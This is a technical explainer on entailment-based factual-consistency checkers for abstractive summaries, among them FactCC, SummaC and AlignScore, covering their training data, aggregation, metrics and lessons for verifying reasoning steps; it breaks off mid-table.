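# Entailment-based factual-consistency checkers for summaries, and what they teach about verifying reasoning steps

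## What does a factual-consistency checker do, and how is that like checking a reasoning step?

A factual-consistency checker is a program that scores whether a source document supports a summary of it. Researchers began building many of these checkers around 2019 because summarizers had shifted from extractive methods, which copy the most important sentences of the source, to abstractive methods, which restate the source in new sentences. The new sentences read better but can more easily include claims the source doesn't support. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. For each of the four neural summarizers in the study, more than 70% of the summaries contained words that the article did not support.

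Many factual-consistency checkers, including FactCC and SummaC, test for entailment, meaning whether the summary follows from the source. More recently, researchers have applied the same methods to the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes to reach an answer. A step verifier judges whether one step of that reasoning is justified. Up to a point, this is the same task, with evidence and earlier steps in place of the source.

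*The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses a news item, condensed here, about a magnitude-4.8 earthquake that struck north of the Italian city of Lucca. People felt it as far away as Milan and Florence, and nobody had yet reported injuries or damage. The item also refers to a 2009 quake in L'Aquila, in the central Abruzzo region, that killed almost 300 people. Suppose a summarizer produces three sentences from this item: a 4.8-magnitude quake struck near Lucca; people in Milan felt it; it killed at least seven people.

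A checker should give high scores to the sentences about Lucca and Milan and a low score to the one about deaths. It then needs a rule for combining the three scores into one score for the summary, a step called aggregation. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives scores for a case with the same structure, four source sentences and three summary sentences, the last of which is unsupported. The summary sentences' best scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. Whether 0.67 passes depends on where the cutoff is set.

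### Entailment and its three labels

The scores come from an entailment model, or natural language inference (NLI) model, which takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns a probability for each of three labels. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true, contradiction if it must then be false, and neutral if neither holds. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates all three with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

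In the Italian example, the claim of seven deaths is neutral, because bodies could have been found the next morning even if nobody had yet reported injuries. A checker usually doesn't need to distinguish neutral from contradiction, so it treats both as unsupported.

Entailment models learn these labels from sentence pairs that crowdworkers wrote. For the Stanford corpus, SNLI, Bowman and colleagues showed about 2,500 workers a photo caption without the photo and asked for one caption that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. SNLI has 570,152 pairs, with premises averaging 14 words and hypotheses 8. The main earlier source, the hand-labelled Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenge sets, had fewer than a thousand examples per set. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia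 and Bowman (2017) used the same method for ten genres, from government reports to telephone calls. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs, and its premises average 22 words, which is still much shorter than a news article.

A checker also inherits some conventions from the recipe. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if they describe the same boat. SNLI's workers had to describe a single scene, which largely implies that the boat is the same. This convention suits summaries, since a summary is about the events in its source. The convention on world knowledge suits them less well. The instructions for both corpora told workers to use what they knew about the world, so the hypothesis in a pair labelled "entailment" need not follow from the premise's words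 alone.

People find some labels harder than others. In SNLI, chance-corrected agreement between annotators (where 1 is perfect) was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. The lower agreement on neutral is a little unfortunate, because most invented content falls under that label.

### Support and truth

A summary sentence can be true even if the article doesn't support it. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of an article that mentions only "Mr Juncker" and a summary that calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are correct, but neither is in the article, so a checker that flags them is working as defined.

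Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and the like in 800 machine-written summaries. Of these, 441 were unsupported but true, and 421 were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm online, so about half of the unsupported additions were true. Maynez and colleagues had earlier reported that over 90% of added content was wrong, but they judged whole summaries rather than individual additions. They counted a summary as factual only if all three annotators agreed, so a single false name was enough to fail a summary whose other additions were true. Cao and colleagues also studied a different summarizer, and the figures do not show how much of the gap comes from that.

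A summary can get a low score even if everything in it is true. Laban and colleagues call a summary that adds accurate background information "accurate but inconsistent" and count it as an error, reasoning that summarizers are mostly wrong when they go beyond the source. That rule of thumb was reasonable for the systems Maynez and colleagues tested, but it becomes less reliable as summarizers' background knowledge improves. It already fails for human writers, since 76.9% of the BBC's own one-sentence summaries, written by journalists and presumably true, contained words the source didn't support.

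The gap runs the other way too. A faithful summary of a false article deserves full marks from a checker.

Maynez and colleagues divide unsupported content into intrinsic and extrinsic errors. An intrinsic error distorts the source by combining its material wrongly. An extrinsic error adds material that nobody could infer from the source. Extrinsic errors were much more common, appearing in 63% to 72% of summaries, depending on the system, while intrinsic errors appeared in 17% to 20%.

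Distortion corresponds only roughly to contradiction, and addition only roughly to neutral, although Huang and colleagues match them this way. One summarizer, given an article on the London mayoral race, called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues class this as a distortion because it misuses terms from the article. But the article neither confirms nor contradicts that Khan had been mayor, so the claim is neutral. In the earthquake example, Huang and colleagues' own faulty summary puts the quake in "central Italy", which they count as contradicting "north". The article places the quake north of Lucca, so the contradiction holds only for a reader who knows where Lucca is. The word "central" does appear in the article, in the sentence about 2009. Distortions tend to use words that all appear in the source, so a program that only counted shared words would miss them.

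### From summary sentences to reasoning steps

A factual-consistency checker takes a source D and a summary sentence s and computes a score for the pair (D, s). A step verifier takes a chain of steps s₁ to sₙ and computes a score for each pair (P, sᵢ), where P is whatever the step should follow from. The two tasks have the same form, and how far the analogy holds beyond that depends on the choice of P.

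*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) sorts reasoning steps by what serves as the premise P. An attribution step states a fact that must be checked against an outside source, so P is a piece of evidence. A logical step draws an inference, so P is the question together with the earlier steps. Some steps are both. In one example, the question is whether California or Texas has the larger population. The chain gives Texas 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, which are two attribution steps, and concludes that Texas is larger, which is a logical step. The figure for Texas is wrong and the conclusion is false, but the conclusion still counts as logically correct because it follows from the figures given. In the same way, a summary can be supported by its source and still be false.

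Choosing the wrong P makes the test unreliable even if the entailment model makes no mistakes. If P gives only California's population, the correct label for the step about Texas is neutral, because the step adds a new fact. A verifier that treated neutral as failure would reject a sound step. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) distinguish the two tests as groundedness (does the step agree with the question and the evidence?) and validity (is the inference from earlier steps correct?). In their example, a step gives 1965 as the year Albert Einstein died. The step is ungrounded if the evidence gives 1955, and invalid if earlier steps state that he was born in 1879 and died at 76.

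Some rubrics for reasoning combine truth and support in one score. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) uses a single five-point "factuality" score, for which every step should be both factually correct and grounded in the problem. A false statement and a true but ungrounded one both lose points, and the score does not show which occurred.

A summary comes with its source, but someone has to find the evidence for an attribution step. Jacovi and colleagues retrieved up to three Wikipedia paragraphs per step, then examined 40 steps that the paragraphs did not support and found that 21 were true. In 13 of the 21, the paragraphs were on topic, but confirming the step took extra reasoning or background knowledge, such as which football teams play in Spain's La Liga. In another 6, the search had returned the wrong paragraphs. An "unsupported" label is therefore weaker evidence of an error here than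 it was in the summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined.

### Where a chain differs from a summary

A good summary sentence may repeat the source word for word. A reasoning step that repeats an earlier step is entailed with certainty and gets nobody any closer to the answer. Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, accordingly ask for two properties, correctness and informativeness, and they measure informativeness without any entailment model. They train one language model to produce the answer from the earlier steps alone, and another to produce it from the earlier steps plus the new one. The step's information gain is

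log p(answer | earlier steps, new step) − log p(answer | earlier steps).

A reasoning step that merely repeats its premises should score near zero. Requiring a step to be both entailed and new is slightly odd, since whatever the premises entail was in some sense already there. A good deduction makes the consequence explicit, which an entailment score doesn't measure.

Reasoning steps also depend on several premises at once. For example, the conclusion that Texas is larger than California follows only from both population figures together. Laban and colleagues point out that summaries have this problem when one sentence combines two source sentences, but it is the normal case for deductions. Prasad and colleagues split each step into its separate claims, join the claims that serve as premises, and test whether the joined text entails the conclusion. They also check the conclusion against the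 original problem and the conclusions of earlier steps, but there they require only that nothing contradicts it, so a neutral result passes.

Even the joined premises can fail to support a conclusion, because people and models leave things out. One chain in Prasad and colleagues' paper goes from "gravity causes orbits" to the conclusion that gravity makes the Moon orbit the Earth, without establishing that the Moon orbits the Earth. They mark the inference as incorrect, though many readers would accept it.

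One error can do more damage in a reasoning chain than in a summary. If the summary's sentence about seven deaths is wrong, its sentences about Lucca and Milan are unaffected. If a middle step in a chain is wrong, the steps that depend on it lose their justification, and Jacovi and colleagues do not define logical correctness for steps that follow an incorrect logical step. They call a chain correct only if every step is correct, though an irrelevant step does no harm. Prasad and colleagues similarly score a chain by its worst step, which would lower the score in the SummaC example from 0.67 to 0.04. This rule is harsh on long chains. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being accepted, a ten-step chain is accepted about 60% of the time.

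### Counting the errors

Suppose, with invented figures, that a test set has 1,000 claims, of which 900 are supported and 100 are not. One checker answers "supported" every time, and another tries to check each claim.

| | Supported claims accepted (of 900) | Unsupported claims flagged (of 100) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "supported" | 900 | 0 | 90.0% | 50.0% | 47.4% |
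| Working checker | 765 | 70 | 83.5% | 77.5% | 68.1% |

The checker that never catches anything scores higher on plain accuracy. Some real test sets are about this lopsided, in one direction or the other. Across the six that Laban and colleagues combined, the share of consistent summaries ranges from 6.6% to 90.6%. They therefore report balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracy on supported items and the accuracy on unsupported items. Guessing scores 50% on this measure whatever the mix, while the working checker scores 77.5%, the mean of 765/900 and 70/100.

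Balanced accuracy needs a cutoff, and Laban and colleagues pick a separate one for each dataset using held-out validation examples, which a user with a new kind of text doesn't have. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) needs no cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen supported item scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUC doesn't show that anyone could find a good cutoff in practice.

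Jacovi and colleagues use macro-F1 for reasoning steps, where the classes split roughly 80 to 20. Macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores. The F1 score for a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items given that label that deserve it) and recall (the share of items deserving the label that get it). The working checker raises 205 flags, of which only 70 are right. This 34% precision lowers its F1 on unsupported claims to 46%, whereas balanced accuracy obscures the false alarms.

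Macro-F1 also depends on the proportion of supported and unsupported claims. If the same checker is tested on 500 of each, and its success rate on each kind is unchanged, its balanced accuracy stays at 77.5% but its macro-F1 rises from 68.1% to 77.4%. A classifier with a macro-F1 of 68% on reasoning steps could therefore be as good as one with a balanced accuracy of 77% on summaries.

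## Why did ordinary entailment models fail on summaries, and how did FactCC and SummaC respond?

The simplest factual-consistency checker is an off-the-shelf entailment model, with the article as premise and the summary as hypothesis. When researchers tried versions of this in 2019, the results were often close to guessing. Two well-known fixes followed. FactCC, from Salesforce Research, is a classifier trained on news sentences with deliberate errors. SummaC, from Berkeley and Microsoft, uses ordinary entailment models but compares one sentence of the article with one sentence of the summary at a time. The two teams disagreed about why the earlier models had failed, and SummaC's experiments partly settle the question.

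### Reranking summaries by entailment

Summarizers usually build their output with beam search, which keeps many alternative versions of the summary as it goes along. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tested whether an entailment model could pick a more faithful summary from these alternatives. They scored an alternative S, with sentences s₁ to sₙ, against an article D as follows:

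score(S) = (1/n) · Σⱼ max_{d in D} N(d, sⱼ)

Here N(d, s) is the model's probability that article sentence d entails summary sentence s. The formula takes the maximum over article sentences because one supporting sentence is enough, and the mean over summary sentences because all of them need support.

The articles came from CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news stories with multi-sentence summaries. Crowdworkers labelled five alternative summaries for each of 200 articles, and for 107 of the articles, the five included both a correct and an incorrect summary. The summarizer's first choice was incorrect for 42.1% of these 107 articles. In a second test, the models were given 373 pairs of summary sentences, one correct and one incorrect, along with the article sentence that both were based on, and had to choose the correct one.

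| Entailment model | Training data | Incorrect summary ranked first | Incorrect sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Decomposable attention | SNLI | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoders | MultiNLI | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 39.3% | 32.4% |
| InferSent | MultiNLI | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 28.0% | 35.9% |
| People | – | – | 16.1% |

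Only BERT, a Transformer that Google pretrained on large amounts of general text, made a clear difference to the summaries. It replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one for 25 of the 45 articles whose first choice was incorrect, but did the reverse for 10 others. The other four models have older designs. One of them, decomposable attention, did no better than random choice at reranking, although it scores 86.4% on SNLI's own test.

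Falke and colleagues then ran a final test on 100 new articles, with 100 alternative summaries for each. They used ESIM because they didn't have the fine-tuned BERT model yet. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. This is weak evidence that entailment models can make summaries worse, though later papers cite it for that claim. Reranking improved 11 summaries and worsened 14, and 25 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly more than two-thirds of the time. The result is better evidence that ESIM didn't help, which is unsurprising because it had helped so little on the first set of articles.

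The individual errors are more worrying than the averages. In one article, a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife had opened for inspection a day after his death, but an incorrect summary sentence reads "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five models gave this sentence at least a 96% probability of entailment. BERT ranked the correct alternative higher, at 99%, but no sensible cutoff would have rejected the incorrect one.

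Falke and colleagues suggest that entailment models failed on summaries because news text differs from the captions and other material in their training sets, and because the models tend to rely on shortcuts such as word overlap. Huang and colleagues add in their survey that the premises in entailment datasets are one or a few sentences long, while using a whole article requires working out what its pronouns and other references stand for. Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020) also blame premise length in *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks*. They converted question-answering datasets into entailment data with long premises, and a model trained on this data gave the best results then reported for checking summaries.

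Length can't explain the reranking result, though. The formula never uses a whole article as the premise, since it compares single sentences throughout.

### A whole article as the premise

Length more plausibly explains the other early failure. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and gave it a whole article as the premise and one summary sentence as the hypothesis. On 503 hand-labelled sentences, its balanced accuracy was 51.51%, barely better than guessing. A second BERT model, trained on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, scored 52.07%. Both had F1 scores below 0.09, which, with balanced accuracy so close to 50%, means they gave nearly every sentence the same verdict.

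The setup of the comparison may explain some of this. FactCC has two labels, consistent and inconsistent, so Kryściński and colleagues removed the neutral pairs from MultiNLI and FEVER before training models on them. Those models therefore had no training examples of claims that merely lacked support. The cutoff between the two labels may also have been poor. A model can rank sentences usefully even if it puts nearly all of them on the same side of the cutoff.

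Later figures from Laban and colleagues suggest that a newer model and a tuned cutoff would have helped only a little. They tested a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI on the same 503 sentences, again with whole articles as premises, and tuned the cutoff on separate examples. Its balanced accuracy was 61.3%. Its AUC was 0.62, so it ranked the sentences poorly regardless of the cutoff.

### How FactCC manufactures its training data

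Kryściński and colleagues attributed the failure to differences between news articles and the entailment datasets, and to summarizers making kinds of errors that people don't produce when writing examples by hand. They needed training data that contained those errors, but no labelled set existed and a large one would have been too expensive to collect, so they wrote a program to generate the data.

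The program draws a random sentence from a news article and labels the pair "consistent", because the article supports its own sentence. It then paraphrases the sentence by back-translation, translating it into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and back into English, and labels the paraphrase "consistent" too. Next, it damages both versions in several ways and labels the results "inconsistent". Finally, it adds noise by repeating or deleting random words, so that the classifier learns to handle clumsy output.

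| Change | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | "three city officials" becomes "three municipal officials" | Consistent |
| Entity swap | "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux" | Inconsistent |
| Number swap | a "$12.6million lien" becomes a "$3.45million lien" | Inconsistent |
| Pronoun swap | "his estranged wife" becomes "your estranged wife" | Inconsistent |
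| Negation | "Snow was predicted" becomes "Snow wasn't predicted" | Inconsistent |
| Noise | "Snow was predicted" becomes "Snow was was predicted" | Unchanged |

The replacement names and numbers come from the same article, which is sensible because a classifier can't catch a swap just by checking whether the replacement appears in the text. But this means the swaps never introduce a name or number from outside the article, and some summarizers make that error very often.

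The program generated 1,003,355 examples from CNN/DailyMail articles, 50.2% of them inconsistent. FactCC is a BERT model fine-tuned on these examples. It takes the article and one summary sentence as input, joined into one sequence. BERT computes a vector for a marker at the start of the sequence, and one added layer converts this vector into probabilities for the two labels.

FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74.15% on the 503 sentences, against 51.51% for the MultiNLI model. The sentences came from ten summarizers, and Kryściński and colleagues labelled them themselves because crowdworkers had disagreed too often. Falke and colleagues had needed about nine workers per sentence before the merged labels agreed well with experts' labels. Kryściński's team also used 931 other hand-labelled sentences to choose which saved version of FactCC to keep.

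FactCC's advantage is much smaller on the 373 sentence pairs from the reranking study. It scored the incorrect sentence higher in 30.0% of pairs, compared with 35.9% for BERT trained on MultiNLI and 32.4% for ESIM. The difference from ESIM is about nine pairs. FactCC was trained on whole articles, so single sentences were unfamiliar input, but the result still suggests that much of its lead over the MultiNLI model came from handling long premises better.

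### Marking the evidence and the error

The program records where in the article each sentence came from and which words it changed. Kryściński and colleagues used these records to train a second version, FactCCX, which also marks a supporting span in the article and a suspect span in the summary sentence. One article reported that the blues guitarist B.B. King was back home after a hospital stay, according to Angela Moore, his daughter's publicist. The summarizer wrote "Angela Moore was back home resting and enjoying time with his grandchildren." FactCCX rejected the sentence and highlighted the error.

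The marking lowers accuracy only slightly, to 72.88% for FactCCX, and seems to help people check summaries. Crowdworkers checking 100 sentences took 178 seconds on average with the highlights and 225 seconds without. Their chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low, and some of the rise could come from workers following the same highlights, whether or not those were correct. When workers marked their own spans without seeing the model's, the model's article span lay entirely within theirs about 65% of the time.

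### Why FactCC transferred poorly

A classifier trained on artificial errors may only learn to detect artificial errors. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, found that classifiers trained on data made with FactCC's recipe scored over 90% on held-out artificial errors, but only around 75% on real CNN/DailyMail summaries. They then applied the recipe to XSum, the BBC collection that Maynez and colleagues had used. The resulting classifiers scored between 50.9% and 53.6% on real XSum summaries. Unfamiliar subject matter can't explain these low scores, because the training data came from XSum too.

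The reason seems to be that the errors FactCC was trained on differ from the ones summarizers make. Goyal and Durrett checked summaries by hand and found that 60% of the errors that BART, a strong summarizer of the time, made on XSum were extrinsic additions, which FactCC's swaps don't produce. Summarizers trained on CNN/DailyMail rarely add new facts, and most of their errors come from compressing or merging sentences. One summary put two boys from Delaware "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. FactCC's recipe produces few errors of this kind either, and nearly all of its errors that misstate an event are pronoun swaps.

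Real errors are better training data than program-generated ones, but a checker trained on one summarizer's real errors still doesn't necessarily detect another's. Goyal and Durrett trained the same kind of sentence classifier on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries, and it reached 65.6%. A model that judges each grammatical link between two words separately, trained on the exact words that annotators had marked as unsupported, reached 78.7%. But when they tested the XSum-trained models on CNN/DailyMail, the best score was 55.9%.

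Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, measured how closely FactCC's scores follow human judgements on 2,250 summaries, after adjusting for differences between summarizers and between datasets. The correlation was 0.36 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.07 on XSum. The rank correlations, which consider only the order of the scores, were much closer, at 0.33 and 0.25, so the scores contain more information about XSum than the 0.07 suggests. The types of error FactCC caught and missed match its training data well. Of all the measures they tested, it was the best at catching errors within a statement, such as a wrong name or verb, but it was nearly useless for errors in how sentences connect, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person.

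But extrinsic errors don't account for all of the poor transfer. When Laban and colleagues ran a FactCC classifier on six datasets, it scored 75.9% on FactCC's own test set and no more than 63.1% on any of the others, three of which consist entirely of CNN/DailyMail summaries. Those three label whole summaries, whereas FactCC's test set labels single sentences, and they cover different summarizers. Either difference could have lowered the scores.

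### SummaC's table of sentence pairs

Laban and colleagues went back to ordinary entailment models and changed the input. Their method, SummaC, splits the article into M blocks and the summary into N blocks, normally single sentences. It runs the entailment model on every pair and stores the entailment probabilities in an M × N matrix. The example in the previous section has this matrix:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
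|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Column maximum** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the maximum of each column and averages these maxima, giving the summary a score of 0.67. Without the unsupported third sentence, the score would be 0.985. When Laban and colleagues instead gave an entailment model the whole article and the whole summary at once, it returned a 0.91 probability of entailment despite the unsupported sentence.

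This version needs no training beyond the entailment model's own, so they call it zero-shot. Falke and colleagues had used the same formula for reranking. Laban and colleagues also tried the other combinations of minimum, mean and maximum, and none did better. On average over the six datasets, the maximum followed by the mean scored 72.1%, and the maximum followed by the minimum 68.8%. Averaging over the article sentences instead of taking the maximum lowered the score to 62.8%, since most of an article has nothing to do with any given summary sentence.

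The maximum has a weakness of its own. It depends on one number per column, so a single mistaken high probability is enough to pass an unsupported sentence, and a longer article offers more chances for such a mistake. The second version, SummaC-Conv, therefore uses all the numbers in the column. It sorts them into bins of equal width and counts how many fall in each. With five bins, the first column above (0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00) has two values in the lowest bin, one in the middle bin and one in the highest:

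- Summary sentence 1: (2, 0, 1, 0, 1)
- Summary sentence 2: (3, 0, 0, 0, 1)
- Summary sentence 3: (4, 0, 0, 0, 0)

A learned layer then computes the sentence's score as a weighted sum of the counts. It uses the same weights for every summary sentence, which makes it a convolution, hence the name. The summary's score is the mean of its sentence scores.

The actual system has 50 bins and so only about 50 weights to learn. Laban and colleagues found that 10,000 pairs from FactCC's artificial data were enough to train it. Data that had produced such a narrow classifier could work in SummaC-Conv because the artificial errors only set the weights for combining scores, and the entailment model that produces those scores stays unchanged.

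SummaC-Conv raised the average from 72.1% to 74.4%, but lowered the score on the summaries from Falke and colleagues' study from 70.4% to 64.7%. Its scores are also harder to explain to a user because they come from a weighted histogram, whereas the zero-shot version takes each summary sentence's score from one identifiable article sentence.

Both versions are slow because they run the entailment model M × N times per summary. On one graphics card, they processed about 430 articles a minute. With a single pass over the whole text, the MultiNLI model processed about 6,200 a minute and FactCC about 13,900.

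### Which of the three labels to use

The matrix can also hold the probabilities of contradiction or neutral, and Laban and colleagues trained SummaC-Conv on every combination of the three labels. With their best entailment model, entailment alone scored 74.4%, contradiction alone 72.5% and neutral alone 71.2%. All three together scored 74.0%, so adding the other two labels to entailment didn't help. With a model trained only on MultiNLI, entailment and contradiction each scored 72.6% alone and 73.0% together, while neutral alone scored 66.4%.

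The weak result for neutral makes sense because even a well-supported summary sentence is neutral towards most of the article. A high neutral probability usually means only that two sentences are about different things. The strong result for contradiction is more surprising, because invented content should count as neutral. It may come from the training data's convention that both sentences describe the same scene, which gives a model some reason to treat a differing detail as a contradiction.

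### Whole articles or single sentences?

Kryściński and colleagues had rejected sentence-by-sentence comparison as insufficient, because a summary sentence may combine several parts of the article, and an article sentence may depend on its neighbours for its meaning. In the Italian earthquake item, for example, the sentence about the 2009 disaster might read "The quake killed almost 300 people", with the date and place in the sentence before. Taken alone, that sentence would fully support a summary that reports almost 300 deaths in the new quake. Only the surrounding text shows that it refers to a different earthquake.

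Laban and colleagues argued instead that earlier attempts had failed because entailment models were trained on pairs of sentences but then given whole documents. In their pilot experiments, such models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more.

These positions could both be true, because a checker may need the whole article even if a model trained on MultiNLI can't handle that much text. FactCC's data is a weak test of whether a checker needs the whole article, since every training sentence starts out as a single sentence of the article. Kryściński and colleagues observed that summarizers of the time mostly paraphrased single sentences and short spans, and they left claims that draw on several sentences to future work.

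The early results partly support the granularity explanation. BERT trained on MultiNLI was useful for reranking, where it compared single sentences, but not on FactCC's test, where the premise was an article. The contrast is suggestive, although the tasks differ and one of the models lacked neutral examples. However, ESIM and decomposable attention also compared single sentences but had little or no success.

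SummaC's ablation, which changes one design choice at a time, is a more direct test. Laban and colleagues varied the size of the text pieces given to two entailment models. One was trained only on MultiNLI, and the other was also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset that pairs nearly identical evidence passages that differ in a key fact. The figures are average balanced accuracies over the six datasets, and the learned version is SummaC-Conv.

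| Article pieces | Summary pieces | MultiNLI, zero-shot | MultiNLI, learned | With VitaminC, zero-shot | With VitaminC, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 56.4 | – | 72.1 | – |
| Whole | Sentence | 57.4 | – | 73.1 | – |
| Paragraph | Sentence | 65.2 | 64.7 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| Two sentences | Sentence | 71.2 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 74.7 |
| Sentence | Sentence | 70.3 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 74.4 |
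| Sentence | Whole | 58.7 | 61.1 | 68.4 | 69.4 |

The MultiNLI model scores much higher when texts are split into smaller pieces, rising from 56.4% to 73.5%, but some of that gain comes from the learned weights also used for the higher figure. With the zero-shot rule throughout, the best score is 71.2%, a gain of about 15 points. The starting point is also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports an average of 61.3% for a MultiNLI model given whole texts. Measured from that score, the zero-shot gain would be about 10 points, which is still large.

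For the model also trained on VitaminC, the score rises from 72.1% to 74.7%, and nearly all of the gain comes from the learned weights. Under the zero-shot rule, its score hardly changes with the size of the article pieces. Its best zero-shot result, 73.1%, comes from checking single summary sentences against the whole article, the format FactCC had recommended. Also splitting the article into sentences lowers the score by a point, though differences this small could be noise.

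Laban and colleagues acknowledge that this model is perhaps more robust to granularity, but they still recommend sentence pairs and present granularity as their key insight. Their table supports a narrower conclusion, that splitting the text makes up for a weakness of some entailment models which a different model may not have. On whole texts, this model beats the MultiNLI model by 15.7 points, slightly more than the MultiNLI model gains from the best choice of pieces.

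Training data is the most likely reason for the difference, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The MultiNLI model is a RoBERTa network and the other is an ALBERT network, so the architecture changed along with the data. Among the smaller models that Laban and colleagues tested on sentence pairs, the one trained with VitaminC scored lower than the MultiNLI model under the zero-shot rule (67.9% against 69.5%) but higher with learned weights (71.2% against 69.8%). Those two models also had different architectures. Training a single architecture with and without VitaminC, and testing both versions on whole articles, would show whether the data caused the difference.

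If VitaminC is responsible, practice on long premises isn't the explanation, because VitaminC's premises are short. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average premise is about 28 tokens (words or word fragments) in MultiNLI, 43 in VitaminC and 679 in the articles of the SummaC datasets. More plausibly, VitaminC's near-identical passages train a model to find the detail that decides the question, which it must also do with a long article. Mishra and colleagues could still be right about longer premises, since there may be more than one way to fix the problem.

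The quality of the entailment model explains the reranking failure better than granularity does. Laban and colleagues applied the zero-shot rule to sentence pairs with several models. Decomposable attention, the worst model in the reranking study, scored 56.9% when trained on SNLI. A small pretrained Transformer trained on the same data scored 66.6%. Among the larger Transformers, changing the training data from SNLI to MultiNLI raised the score from 66.6% to 70.9%, which fits the suggestion that SNLI's photo captions prepare a model poorly for news.

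The ablation provides only limited evidence on the objection that a single sentence may not contain enough context. Using blocks of two article sentences improved the learned version by 0.5 points for one model and 0.3 for the other. The gain should have been larger if many summary sentences in these datasets needed two neighbouring article sentences for support. But the blocks don't overlap, so the second and third sentences of an article never appear together, and a pronoun may refer to someone named several paragraphs earlier. The datasets are also all news, and most contain CNN/DailyMail summaries, which stay close to the wording of single sentences. The objection could matter much more for text that combines facts from all over its source.

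The problem is extreme in the bottom row of the table, where the method compares a whole summary with single article sentences. The MultiNLI model's zero-shot score drops to 58.7% because hardly any one sentence can support an entire summary. Laban and colleagues conclude that the article pieces should be at least as large as the summary pieces.

Even well-trained models still have difficulty with very long articles. Schuster and colleagues trained one model on five entailment and fact-checking datasets, including VitaminC. It could handle premises longer than those in its training data, but its performance dropped beyond about 400 tokens. Many such models also have an input limit of 512 tokens and by default discard the rest. The average article in the SummaC datasets is longer than 512 tokens.

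Schuster and colleagues give the model several sentences at once, but not the whole document. Their method first scores every article sentence separately, as SummaC does. It then joins the few sentences with the highest entailment scores and the few with the highest contradiction scores into one short premise, and runs the model again. The second pass can combine facts from different parts of the article. It can also weigh a sentence that seems to support the claim against one that seems to contradict it, whereas SummaC's maximum ignores the contradicting sentence. But if two article sentences support a claim only in combination, the first pass may score each as neutral, and then neither reaches the second pass.

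## What did AlignScore and MiniCheck gain by changing the training data?

SummaC's results left open whether a checker needs careful handling of its input or just a better-trained entailment model. Several later projects tried better training. AlignScore (2023), from the University of California, San Diego, was trained on 4.7 million pairs of texts adapted from seven kinds of language task. MiniCheck (2024), from the University of Texas at Austin, used at most 35,000 new examples, including 14,000 synthetic ones made with GPT-4's help. The new data helped both, but a newer pretrained model with ordinary entailment training performed nearly as well as AlignScore, and more than half of the gain from MiniCheck's synthetic data disappears when the cutoff is tuned.

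### One relation for many tasks

AlignScore replaces entailment with a relation called alignment, which its designers also used in a follow-up model, ALIGN. In *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks*, Zha, Yang and colleagues (2023) define text b as aligned with text a if a supports all the information in b. In their example, text a is "I have been in Kentucky, Kirby." The sentence "I have been in the US" is aligned with it. "Kentucky has the best fried chicken" is not aligned because it can't be inferred from text a, and "I have been in Europe" is not aligned because they count it as a contradiction. Strictly, the Europe sentence is neutral, since a person can visit both places. It contradicts text a only if both sentences describe the same trip, a convention already used in entailment datasets.

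The definition is close to entailment, but it makes it easier to see how other datasets could serve as training data:

| Task | Text a | Text b | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
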